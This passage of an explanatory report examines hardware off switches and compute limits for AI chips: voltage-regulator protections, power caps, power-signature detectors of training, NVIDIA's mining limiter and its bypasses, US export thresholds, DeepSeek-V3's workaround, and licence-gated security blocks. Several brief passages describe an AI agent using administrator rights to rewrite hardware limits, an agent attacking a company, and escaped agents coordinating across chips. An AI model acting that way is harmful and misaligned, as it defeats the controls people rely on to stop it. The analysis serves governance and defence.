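| Rack breaker | Installation engineer | Milliseconds to hundreds of milliseconds | Not on a simple breaker |

### When software could rewrite the limits

*PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) showed that a writable limit can let an attacker destroy a server's processor. On a widely used server motherboard, an attacker with administrator rights but no physical access could change both the processor's supply voltage and the regulator's overcurrent protection. The voltage reached 2.84 volts on a processor with a specified maximum of 1.52. Chen and Oswald permanently destroyed two processors, then stopped for environmental and financial reasons.

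The attack worked because software on the server could change the settings of the regulator's protection circuit. It didn't depend on a faulty component in the circuit. A protection is fixed only if the system it protects can't change the protection's settings.

As a long-term fix, Chen and Oswald recommend replacing the regulator with one that has a hardwired voltage limit. They thought securing the firmware might not be enough, because a later attack could reach the same settings another way. The regulator's passcode was also, in their view, too short to resist guessing, which is a reason to be cautious about password protection on other controllers. They also suggest a filter that blocks dangerous commands before they reach the regulator. The maker's next generation of boards already blocked the attacks Chen and Oswald had found.

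With a hardwired ceiling on the regulator's voltage, a processor that normally uses between 0.6 and 1 volt could still request any voltage in that range, and only requests above the ceiling would fail.

The study covered ordinary server processors, so it doesn't show that the regulators on current AI accelerators have the same weakness. But those regulators often use the same kind of management connection, and an AI agent with administrator rights on its own server would be in much the same position as the attacker in the study.

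On another maker's board, Chen and Oswald found that software could switch off the processor's regulator, and the server then stayed down until someone physically cycled its power. A latched kill switch should behave in roughly this way, but here an attacker could use it to take a server out of service. An off switch for AI chips needs protection against unauthorised use as well as tampering.

### Why a harmful program doesn't trip them

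Even limits that no software could change would make a poor kill switch, because a harmful program can run at normal power. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the power draw of a server with two NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs while a language model with 27 billion weights worked as a coding agent. The GPUs together drew about 800 watts while the model generated text. Each could draw up to 600 watts, so neither was near its limit.

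When the agent ran a command or a test, the GPUs' combined power draw fell to about 150 watts, because the server's ordinary processors did most of that work. An agent affects other systems by running commands, so if this one had been attacking a hospital's network, its GPUs would have drawn the least power while the attack commands were running.

Energy per word fragment was no more informative. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the GPUs used 17.53 joules per fragment on hard competition mathematics and 17.51 on easier problems. The harder problems took more energy in total because the model wrote longer answers. Both tasks were mathematical, so this is limited evidence about harmful content, but it fits how such models work, because generating a fragment takes much the same arithmetic whether the text is a proof or a phishing email.

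An operator could lower the threshold until the agent tripped it. On this server, any combined limit below 800 watts would trip when the agent generated text, but also when the same model solved homework problems or answered customers at a similar power. A limit meant to stop one particular use has to depend on something other than power draw.

### How much performance survives a power cap

Even if a low power cap can't single out a harmful program, it might slow every program down in an emergency. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues tested this in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), using NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs, which have the same peak computing speed but different memory. They lowered the cap from 700 to 200 watts in 100-watt steps and ran two benchmarks 50 times on each GPU at every setting.

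The matrix multiplication benchmark keeps the arithmetic units busy. Above 500 watts, each extra 100 watts improved its performance by only about 10%. Going down from 700 to 500 watts therefore leaves roughly

$$\frac{1}{1.1^2}\approx 83\%$$

of the performance for 71% of the power. A training run that slowed by the same amount would take 121 days instead of 100. The benchmark uses more precise arithmetic than most AI training, so the real figure could differ.

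The other benchmark mostly moves data to and from memory, and the H100 lost no speed on it even when capped at 200 watts. The H200, whose faster memory needs more power, slowed down at caps of 300 watts and below. With the cap at 200 watts, it still drew about 250, so a GPU can exceed its software power cap.

How fast a language model runs often depends on memory speed too, because generating each token for a single user means fetching a large part of the weights. Luo and colleagues found that their Blackwell GPUs produced about 48 tokens a second at power caps of 600, 500 and 400 watts. At 300 watts, the speed fell by a factor of 3.1.

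| GPU and workload | Change in cap | Cut in cap | Performance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, matrix multiplication | 700 to 500 W | 29% | About 83% |
| H100, memory benchmark | 700 to 200 W | 71% | 100% |
| Blackwell, language model with one request | 600 to 400 W | 33% | 100% |
| Blackwell, language model with one request | 600 to 300 W | 50% | 32% |

A regulator who ordered a one-third cut in the power cap would not have slowed the language model on this task, partly because it drew only about 420 watts per GPU without a binding cap. The sharp drop in speed at 300 watts would also be hard to use, because the power level at which it occurs depends on the GPU and the workload. When the same server handled four requests a second, the 300-watt cap reduced its speed by a smaller proportion than its power.

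Even after the severe slowdown, the model generated about 15 fragments a second, faster than a person can type. The operator can't lower the cap to zero, because nvidia-smi accepts only caps above the GPU's minimum. A power cap might give people more time to respond to a dangerous system, but they would need another way to stop it.

### Identifying the workload from its power draw

The pattern of the power draw contains more information than the amount. In April, Ansari (2026) wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power monitoring alone couldn't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Several studies since then have made that conclusion partly out of date. They are meant to help verify agreements that restrict training, so they focus mainly on distinguishing training from inference and other work.

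*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used once-a-second samples of nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already report, including power and temperature. Such readings pass through software that the GPU's operator controls, so *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead used a current probe clamped around the supply cables of an H200. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also used a probe on an H200, but recorded for hours at a time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single meter on a whole data centre.

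| Study | Test data | Result | Decision stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives | Trained classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads | 97% accuracy on models absent from the training data | Trained classifier |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings with one small model | At least 99.9% of five-second training windows flagged, one false alarm in 8.8 hours | Model fitted to permitted work |
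| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power in five-minute windows | At least 96% of training detected at 1% false alarms | Designed algorithm |

These figures are for operators who don't disguise their training. Kimpson's detection rate also held for the disguises Kimpson tested, but Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy fell to between 43 and 87% in the hardest disguised cases.

Training is recognisable by its weight updates, which inference lacks. Gargiulo and Kulp explain that an update is probably limited more by memory speed than by arithmetic, so it appears as a quieter stretch in the current. Their classifier and Kimpson's detector both use only the pattern of the current and ignore its absolute size, whereas an overcurrent limit responds only to its size.

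Recognising the pattern usually takes a trained model. Rahman and Tajdari, like Gargiulo and Kulp, used a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees fitted to labelled examples. A random forest is much simpler than a language model, but it is still learned, so its errors depend on the examples and nobody can check its threshold by reading a resistor's value. Gargiulo and Kulp added one fixed-threshold rule that detects the brief dip during a weight update, but it only corrects some of the forest's decisions.

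Kimpson's detector learns only from recordings of permitted work, without examples of forbidden training, and flags anything that departs from them. In a day-long test, it caught all 188 training episodes hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. That delay is far too slow to protect against a short circuit but fast enough to catch a training run that lasts weeks.

The detector's accuracy depends on its recordings. When Kimpson fitted it to one kind of permitted work but included another when setting the threshold, it missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm. Running some known training and checking for an alarm exposed this fault, much as test pulses expose a stuck channel in safe torque off. The check didn't expose every fault, because if an operator secretly trained a model while the inspector was making the recordings, the detector could flag ordinary training and still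 miss the hidden kind.

Kimpson and colleagues came closest to a non-learned detector. Training on many GPUs alternates between computing and exchanging data about once a second, which gives the power draw a regular beat. The beat drifts as GPUs heat up or slow down. In simulations, a filter tuned to a fixed frequency detected 98% of training runs with a steady beat but only 23% when the beat drifted by 0.4 hertz. The researchers' algorithm tracks the beat as it drifts and detected every run at that drift. People designed the algorithm and can inspect it, although they set its threshold from simulated examples of permitted work. It works with a meter that takes two readings a second.

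However, the algorithm detects training by its regular schedule, and other work, such as processing a large batch of documents, can produce a similar rhythm. In the researchers' test on a real A100 GPU, the card's own power management also produced a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 hertz, within the range the algorithm searches. NVIDIA's power-smoothing function, which reduces power swings in large data centres, might weaken the signal further. Nobody has yet tested the algorithm in a real data centre.

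False alarms matter more if the detector can cut the power than if it only alerts an inspector. At Rahman and Tajdari's rate, a single check of 10,000 GPUs doing permitted work would wrongly stop about 300 of them. Kimpson's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 nuisance trips an hour across 10,000 GPUs. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, so the true rate could be much lower or higher.

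None of these studies tested a way to separate harmful inference from harmless inference. The OpenAI agent that hacked a start-up was presumably running on a finished model, so even a perfect training detector would not have stopped it.

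## Two attempts to limit what a chip is used for

Detectors of AI training have run only in experiments, but two other attempts to restrict how people use processors have reached customers. In 2021, NVIDIA began slowing down programs that mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum on its gaming cards. Since 2022, the US government has restricted sales of fast AI chips to China, regardless of what programs the buyers intend to run.

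### Slowing Ethereum mining

Until 2022, people earned Ethereum by running the same calculation, a hash function, over and over on graphics cards. A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. Miners tried inputs until the output fell below a target, so a card's earnings depended on its hash rate, the number of inputs it tried per second.

Miners and gamers wanted the same graphics cards. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that NVIDIA would make its new RTX 3060 card less attractive to miners. The card's driver, the software a computer uses to control it, would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about 50%, while games would run at full speed. NVIDIA also launched a separate line of mining processors without display outputs.

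NVIDIA didn't publish the attributes, but one unusual attribute of Ethereum's algorithm was that each hash required many small reads from random places in a table of several gigabytes. Miners couldn't easily disguise the work, because the network rejected results from any other function. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* described detection as easy enough but predicted that the limit would fail, because miners would only need to defeat one driver to remove the limit from every RTX 3060.

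An NVIDIA spokesman replied that the limiter was more than a driver, because a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented its removal. Within weeks, NVIDIA itself released a driver with the limiter switched off.

| Date | Event | Ethereum mining speed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | The RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limiter | About 50% |
| March 2021 | NVIDIA releases driver 470.05 by mistake | Limiter off on the RTX 3060 |
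| May 2021 | NVIDIA introduces an updated limiter on new cards | About 50% |
| August 2021 | The mining company NiceHash partly bypasses it | Up to 70% |
| 7 May 2022 | NiceHash announces a complete bypass | 100% on all but two limited models |
| Later in 2022 | NiceHash partly unlocks the last two models | 90% |

Notebookcheck identifies the mistaken driver, and Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports the limiter's return. According to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*, the updated version went into every RTX 30 series card except the RTX 3090. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) gives the date of the complete bypass, and TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* notes that several outlets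 tested and confirmed it. The figure for the last two models, the RTX 3050 and a 12-gigabyte version of the RTX 3080, comes from Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

The mistaken release is the most useful part of this history for anyone designing an off switch. A handshake can confirm that a driver comes from NVIDIA, but not that NVIDIA meant to release it. All three parts of the handshake relied on the same source, so one mistake there disabled them together, which is called a common-cause failure. NVIDIA couldn't recall the downloaded copies, and cards already on sale could keep using them, so the fix had to come in new cards.

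The limiter did reasonably well as a commercial measure. It halved mining speed, so a miner needed two cards to earn what one had earned before, and even the August 2021 bypass restored only 70% of the income. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, about four months after the complete bypass, so the limiter held at least partly for most of the time that NVIDIA needed it. But NVIDIA lost little when a miner got around the limiter. It would be hard to call a kill switch a safeguard if its own maker accidentally disabled it within a month and its opponents fully defeated it within fifteen months.

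Unlike an overcurrent comparator, NVIDIA's limiter also had to withstand people who wanted to defeat it. Thousands of owners had physical access to their cards and stood to double their income by doing so. Companies running AI chips would have a similar motive to remove a limit that slowed their work.

### Performance thresholds for chips sold to China

The US Commerce Department instead limited how fast a chip could be, regardless of what program it ran. Its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, set the first thresholds in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

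Its measure of speed is now called total processing performance, or TPP. It multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so

$$TPP = 989\times16\approx 15{,}800$$

Multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes stops a maker from lowering the score by quoting the speed for longer numbers, which take more work. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so its score is the same for both.

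Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it reached 4,800 on this measure and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, the figure in Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The bureau presumed it would refuse licences for most buyers in China. The second condition made sense because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so slow links ought to make a large group less useful for training without affecting single chips.

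But the rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so NVIDIA could still sell a chip that didn't meet one of them. It made the H800, a version of the H100 for China with the connection between chips cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 did the arithmetic that AI uses as fast as the H100, at more than three times the performance threshold.

### Training DeepSeek-V3 on slower links

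DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 language model on 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The slower links connected the eight GPUs in each server, and a network called InfiniBand connected the servers.

V3's structure requires a lot of communication between GPUs. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and the model sends each word fragment, or token, to only a few of them. This saves arithmetic, but DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so each token's data had to travel to the right experts and back. The company also divided the model's layers into 16 stages on different GPUs, each passing its results to the next.

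DeepSeek's main remedy was to make the GPUs compute and communicate at the same time. Suppose a GPU computes for 6 milliseconds and has to send 1 gigabyte. The H800's bandwidth of 400 gigabytes per second covers both directions, so it sends at 200 gigabytes per second and takes 5 milliseconds. An H100 would take 2.2 milliseconds.

| | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first, then send | 8.2 ms | 11 ms |
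| Compute and send together | 6 ms | 6 ms |

In this example, the slower link makes the step 34% longer if the GPU calculates and communicates in turn, but adds no time if it does both at once. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, overlaps one batch's calculations with another's communication by feeding batches of data into the pipeline from both ends. DeepSeek reported that this could completely hide the time taken by the main kinds of communication.

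DeepSeek also wrote its own software for moving data, to use the full capacity of the links while occupying less of each GPU. Other software changes reduced the memory needed for training, which let DeepSeek avoid splitting single matrix multiplications across several GPUs, a common technique that depends heavily on fast links. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek also equipped each server with eight InfiniBand cards to make up for part of the lost bandwidth. Each card can carry 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, and DeepSeek's software achieved more than 40.

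*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that DualPipe keeps two copies of the model's weights, which takes extra memory, and that a share of each GPU's processing units handles communication instead of arithmetic. DeepSeek put that share at 20 of 132 units, or 15%, though an H100 would also have needed some units for communication. The review also notes that later work removed the need to feed the pipeline from both ends. Once a team has published such a method, other teams can use it without repeating the work.

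The whole training took 2.788 million GPU hours, of which 2.664 million went on the main stage, when the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. With 2,048 GPUs, the total comes to

$$\frac{2{,}788{,}000}{2{,}048\times24}\approx 57\text{ days}$$

DeepSeek estimated the cost at about 5.6 million dollars, assuming a rental price of 2 dollars per GPU hour. This excludes earlier research and test runs.

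### The argument over DeepSeek

V3 performed about as well as some leading American models, and many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed. In their view, the slower links had merely pushed DeepSeek to write better software.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), arguing that V3 was an expected point on a curve of falling costs and that developers with more chips would benefit from the same improvements. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei had an interest in the question. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent fund had access to about 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation. If so, V3's training run used about 4% of them.

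These positions are about different limits, one on link speed and the other on arithmetic. The limit on link speed failed, at least for training on 2,048 chips, because DeepSeek found a way to hide most of the delay. V3 isn't evidence that a limit on arithmetic would have failed too, since the H800 could do AI arithmetic as fast as the H100. Nobody has published the same training run on H100s, so the effect of the slower links is unknown, but DeepSeek's account suggests that it was small.

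The US government had already reached a similar judgement about link speed, a year before DeepSeek released V3. According to the National Law Review, the October 2023 rule dropped the bandwidth condition. Export Compliance Daily quotes the Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation that some chips below the 2022 thresholds were still useful for training. By then, Chinese companies had been able to buy H800s for months, and a new threshold does not affect chips already delivered. The bureau rejected longer notice periods in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), partly because they would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment.

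The new rule covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, regardless of its links. It also covered chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was at least 5.92. Without this second test, a maker could have avoided the rule by splitting a large chip into smaller ones. For example, an 800-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 4,800 has a density of 6. If it were split into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,600 and the same density, so each would still need a licence. A maker could still have avoided the rule by splitting it into four, because each chip would have a TPP of only 1,200.

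NVIDIA responded with another chip for China, the H20. It had less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, but the same link speed and faster memory. Running a finished model often depends on memory speed, so the H20 could be better than the H100 at that work despite being much worse for training.

### The rules at the end of 2026

By 2026, the government was relaxing the limit on individual chips while tightening access to large numbers of them. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with a case-by-case review for chips below a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. These include NVIDIA's H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic performance and has faster memory. An independent American laboratory must confirm the specifications before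 export, but it may test just a sample from each batch. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of that product's shipments to American customers.

Like a converter, the laboratory measures a physical property and compares it with a number. The exporter's other duties are harder to check this way. For example, the buyer has to screen its customers to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

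Remote use matters because a company can rent time on a chip in a foreign data centre without owning it or bringing it into the country. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that its licence rules also applied to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains. In November it went further with a rule on remote access, which the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents as bringing such access into line with the existing controls on shipments.

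Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes the new threshold, in force since 19 November. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The count includes data centres linked to work as a unit. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips.

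| Rule | What it measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Arithmetic and link speed of one chip | TPP of 4,800 and 600 GB/s |
| October 2023 | Arithmetic of one chip, or arithmetic and density | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92; lower limits for a second group |
| January 2026, for case-by-case review | Arithmetic and memory speed of one chip | TPP below 21,000 and below 6,500 GB/s |
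| November 2026 | Total arithmetic that data centres provide to certain customers | TPP of 12 million |

Sales have depended as much on politics as on thresholds. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the January change to President Trump's announcement that approved Chinese customers could buy H200s, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the United States. China then restricted imports. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November, and NVIDIA had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, which could repeat V3's training in 12 days if they worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's chips.

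### The same arithmetic for different purposes

NVIDIA could recognise Ethereum mining because every miner had to run the same unusual function. AI developers don't have to run any one function, and can change the model, the order of the calculations or the precision of the numbers. Their work still consists mostly of multiplying matrices, but so does much scientific computing. Wuebbling's announcement lists weather simulation, gene sequencing, deep learning and robotics among the uses people had found for NVIDIA's gaming cards.

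The RTX 3060 can run a trained model to sharpen the picture in games, so a limiter that slowed all AI arithmetic would also slow the games that NVIDIA wanted to protect. A limiter for training alone is more likely to work, because weight updates detectably change a GPU's power draw. It wouldn't stop harmful uses of a finished model, though, since the chip does much the same arithmetic whatever the prompt.

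The export rules shift this difficulty from the chip to a licensing officer. A chip has the same TPP whether it forecasts storms or trains a model to design weapons, so the officer must judge its purpose from documents about the buyer. The officer can make distinctions that no circuit on the chip could, but does so months before the program runs, and the buyer may later run something else. The system also depends on the chip reaching the buyer named on the form. In December, senators questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the smuggling of chips to China, according to ABC News.

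### Many chips below the limit

Converter designers know that parallel parts add up, so some regulators limit the total current as well as the current in each phase. The total is easy to limit because all the phases feed one output, where a circuit can sum their currents.

AI chips have no common output of this kind. A buyer who can't get one fast chip can connect several slower ones, though this takes more links, electricity and engineering. The October 2023 rule made this less attractive by limiting performance density, but it didn't cap how many permitted chips a buyer could connect.

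The November 2026 rule does count the total. Its threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H200s, while DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million. V3's cluster would therefore have needed a licence if DeepSeek had rented it in a foreign data centre. But TPP is a rate, and the size of a training run is a rate multiplied by time. With 760 H800s, and the same efficiency, DeepSeek would have needed

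$$\frac{2{,}788{,}000}{760\times24}\approx 153\text{ days}$$

instead of 57. A moderate overload eventually melts a fuse, but the 12 million threshold lets a patient user run for as long as they like.

The other weakness is that linked data centres share one threshold, so someone has to find out which ones are linked. A customer might rent 700 GPUs from each of three unrelated companies and connect them over the internet. No supplier would exceed the limit, and the suppliers might not know about one another.

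*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, proposes enforcing such a limit in the chip. Its "fixed set" restricts which chips may communicate at high speed. One way to build it would be to give each chip a cryptographic identity and a permanent list of partners. Before accepting a fast connection, a chip would check the other chip's identity and refuse if it was not on the list. The chips could still exchange data with the outside world over a slow connection, so customers could send questions and receive answers.

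The decision stage here is non-learned and needs no knowledge of the program. It also turns a limit per chip into a limit per group. If a set contained 256 H800s, a single set would need about 15 months to repeat V3's training. A run of 10²⁶ operations, a common legal threshold for the largest models, would take it almost 38 years. This estimate uses a standard rule of thumb, that training takes about six operations per active weight per token. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, which gives

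$$6\times(37\times10^{9})\times(14.8\times10^{12})\approx3.3\times10^{24}$$

operations, about a thirtieth of 10²⁶.

The size of the set would be hard to choose, since a cloud company with honest customers might want thousands of chips in one group. Repairs would also be awkward, because a failed chip's replacement would not be on the other chips' lists. Anyone who wanted a larger set would have an obvious reason to attack a procedure for updating the lists. If firmware enforced the list, whoever controlled the firmware could rewrite the list, as Chen and Oswald rewrote the limits of a server's voltage regulator.

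A more basic objection is that the fixed set, like the H800, relies on slow links to keep chips from working together. The H800's links lost only about half their speed, while a fixed set could make the outside link thousands of times slower. Developers couldn't hide a delay that long just by overlapping communication with computation, but they can also communicate less. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on eight separate groups of chips that rarely exchanged updates. The models performed as well as ones trained in the usual way, with 500 times less communication. If the method works as well for the largest models, a fixed set would have to restrict its outside link severely enough to interfere with ordinary customers.

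The fixed set also does little to limit models that are already trained. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and separate copies don't need fast links. Someone with 100 sets could run an agent on each, and the agents could coordinate through short messages over the slow connections. The proposal would be useful against a large training run, but it could not contain an agent that had already escaped.

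### How better software weakens a threshold

The permitted current in a copper wire stays the same from year to year because software can't change how much the copper heats up. But an AI threshold set at a fixed number of operations permits more capable models each year, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated these gains at about sixfold a year. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, then after t years it takes

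$$C(t)=\frac{10^{26}}{6^{t}}$$

and the time for the requirement to fall by a factor k is

$$t=\frac{\ln k}{\ln 6}$$

The requirement halves in under five months and falls to a tenth in about 15. Suppose a regulator considers models trained with 10²⁶ operations dangerous and, to keep a company from training one, limits it to 12 million TPP, or 760 H800s. Training V3 would take this company 153 days, and a model trained with 10²⁶ operations needs about 30 times as much computation.

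| Time since the regulator set the limit | Operations needed for the same capability | Training time on 760 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | About 13 years |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | About 2 years |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | About 4 months |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ | About 3 weeks |

The limit is an effective barrier in the first year but hardly an obstacle after the second, even though the chips and their number stay the same. This result isn't very sensitive to the estimated rate of efficiency improvement. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, training time would fall to four months after 3.3 years instead of two years.

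Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) suggests that this has already happened to the 10²⁶ threshold. California's 2025 frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than that many operations. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that were the most capable at the time. Anthropic also found that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders may not be able to tell which models exceed a threshold.

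Compute still matters, and Anthropic calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company limited to 760 GPUs would fall behind one using the same methods with 100,000. A threshold can therefore preserve a lead for longer than it can keep a company from reaching a particular capability.

The cost of using a model is falling faster still. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score is falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy fell much faster than that average, from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop. If the average fall came entirely from needing less computation, 760 GPUs could do work that had required almost 10,000 a year earlier. Cheaper chips and lower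 prices probably account for part of the fall, so the actual reduction in computation is smaller. A threshold in dollars, like the one in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, also becomes less effective as costs fall.

A limit built into a chip is harder to revise than a number in a law, which the US government has changed several times since 2022. A limit set by a resistor becomes outdated while the chip is still in use, and an attacker may be able to raise one set by software. A chipmaker could add one-time fuses that allow the limit to be lowered but never raised. To keep pace with sixfold gains, however, the chipmaker would have to cut the chip's speed to less than 3% of the original within two years, which would slow weather forecasting as much as AI training.

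## A proposal to build thousands of off switches into each chip

Designers who build a speed limit into a chip have to anticipate years of better software. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes letting the chip run at full speed, but only while an outside authority keeps approving it. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would be spread across each AI accelerator. Each block would control a small piece of the chip's ordinary logic and disable it unless the block had recently received a licence, a short message with the authority's digital signature. Petrie leaves open who the authority should be, but suggests national regulators or countries that have joined an international agreement.

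### How a block gets permission to run

Every block goes through the same cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so its piece of logic doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random number, which goes to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authority signs the number with a private key and sends back the result as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds a set amount to the allowance.
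5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its piece of logic until another licence arrives.

The signature relies on public-key cryptography, in which one key creates signatures and another can only check them. The chip needs only the checking key, which the manufacturer wires into the circuit. Someone who takes the chip apart can read this key but can't use it to make licences. Software can't change the key, just as it can't change a limit set by a resistor.

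The random number prevents owners from using a licence twice, because each licence matches only one number. Suppose a million chips have 10,000 blocks each, and every block receives two licences a day for five years. That makes 3.65 × 10¹³ licences. With 128-bit numbers, the chance that a new number matches any earlier one is about

$$\frac{3.65\times10^{13}}{2^{128}}\approx10^{-25}$$

A block can control almost any logic the chip needs to work. Petrie's simplest example is a switch that sends a packet of data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. If the switch stops, data no longer reaches the right place and the chip's results are wrong.

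Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. On an NVIDIA H100, which has 80 billion transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up

$$\frac{10{,}000\times40{,}000}{80\times10^{9}}=0.5\%$$

of the total. Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget once designers add defences against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its supply voltage. Power measurements are mainly a threat to circuits that hold a secret, and the main version of Petrie's block holds none. Protection against voltage disturbances would take extra space, but even blocks three times as large would use only 1.5% of the chip.

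### What an attacker would have to do

To defeat Petrie's design, an attacker has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them, whereas attackers usually need to find only one weakness. The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, that is 100 million blocks, or ten dollars per block. Editing circuits one by one with an ion beam is hardly possible on that budget, and the most common ion-beam tools can't resolve the smallest features of a modern chip.

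An attacker could spend less by targeting many blocks at once. A sudden change in supply voltage can make a circuit skip a check, so Petrie proposes that the blocks run their checks at random times. An attacker might also write programs that use only the parts of the chip that no block controls. Designers would therefore have to confirm that every data path passes through several blocks.

### Stopping when permission runs out

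The blocks form a dead-man's switch, which stops operation unless licences keep arriving. Like safe torque off, the blocks respond to a missing signal, so withholding a licence works wherever the chip is. A remote off signal would be useless against the owners who matter most, because someone with a smuggled chip can disconnect it from the internet and put it in a shielded room.

Mark Nitzberg, executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested a faster version in September 2026. As Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, each data-centre chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute.

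The size of a licence determines how quickly such a switch works, because the chip stops only when its allowance runs out. An earlier design, Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, includes an example licence for 10¹⁵ clock cycles. On a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second, it would last

$$\frac{10^{15}}{1.5\times10^{9}\times86{,}400}\approx7.7\text{ days}$$

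If the authority decided to stop the chip just after issuing this licence, the chip could keep computing for over a week, whereas safe torque off acts within milliseconds.

A shorter licence allows a quicker stop but makes the chip more dependent on its connection. If chips needed a new licence every minute, a two-minute network failure would halt every data centre it affected. Petrie prefers licences that last for days, which would give operators time to restore the connection, use a satellite link or carry the licences in on a storage device.

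The allowance also measures work instead of time, so a chip that stays powered but idle keeps its allowance. An owner could save a week's allowance and use it months after the authority stopped issuing licences. A clock in each block could add an expiry date, but designers would then have to protect the clock from tampering. A power cut resets every block to zero, so after a blackout a data centre needs new licences for all its chips before they can work.

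### A switch without a detector

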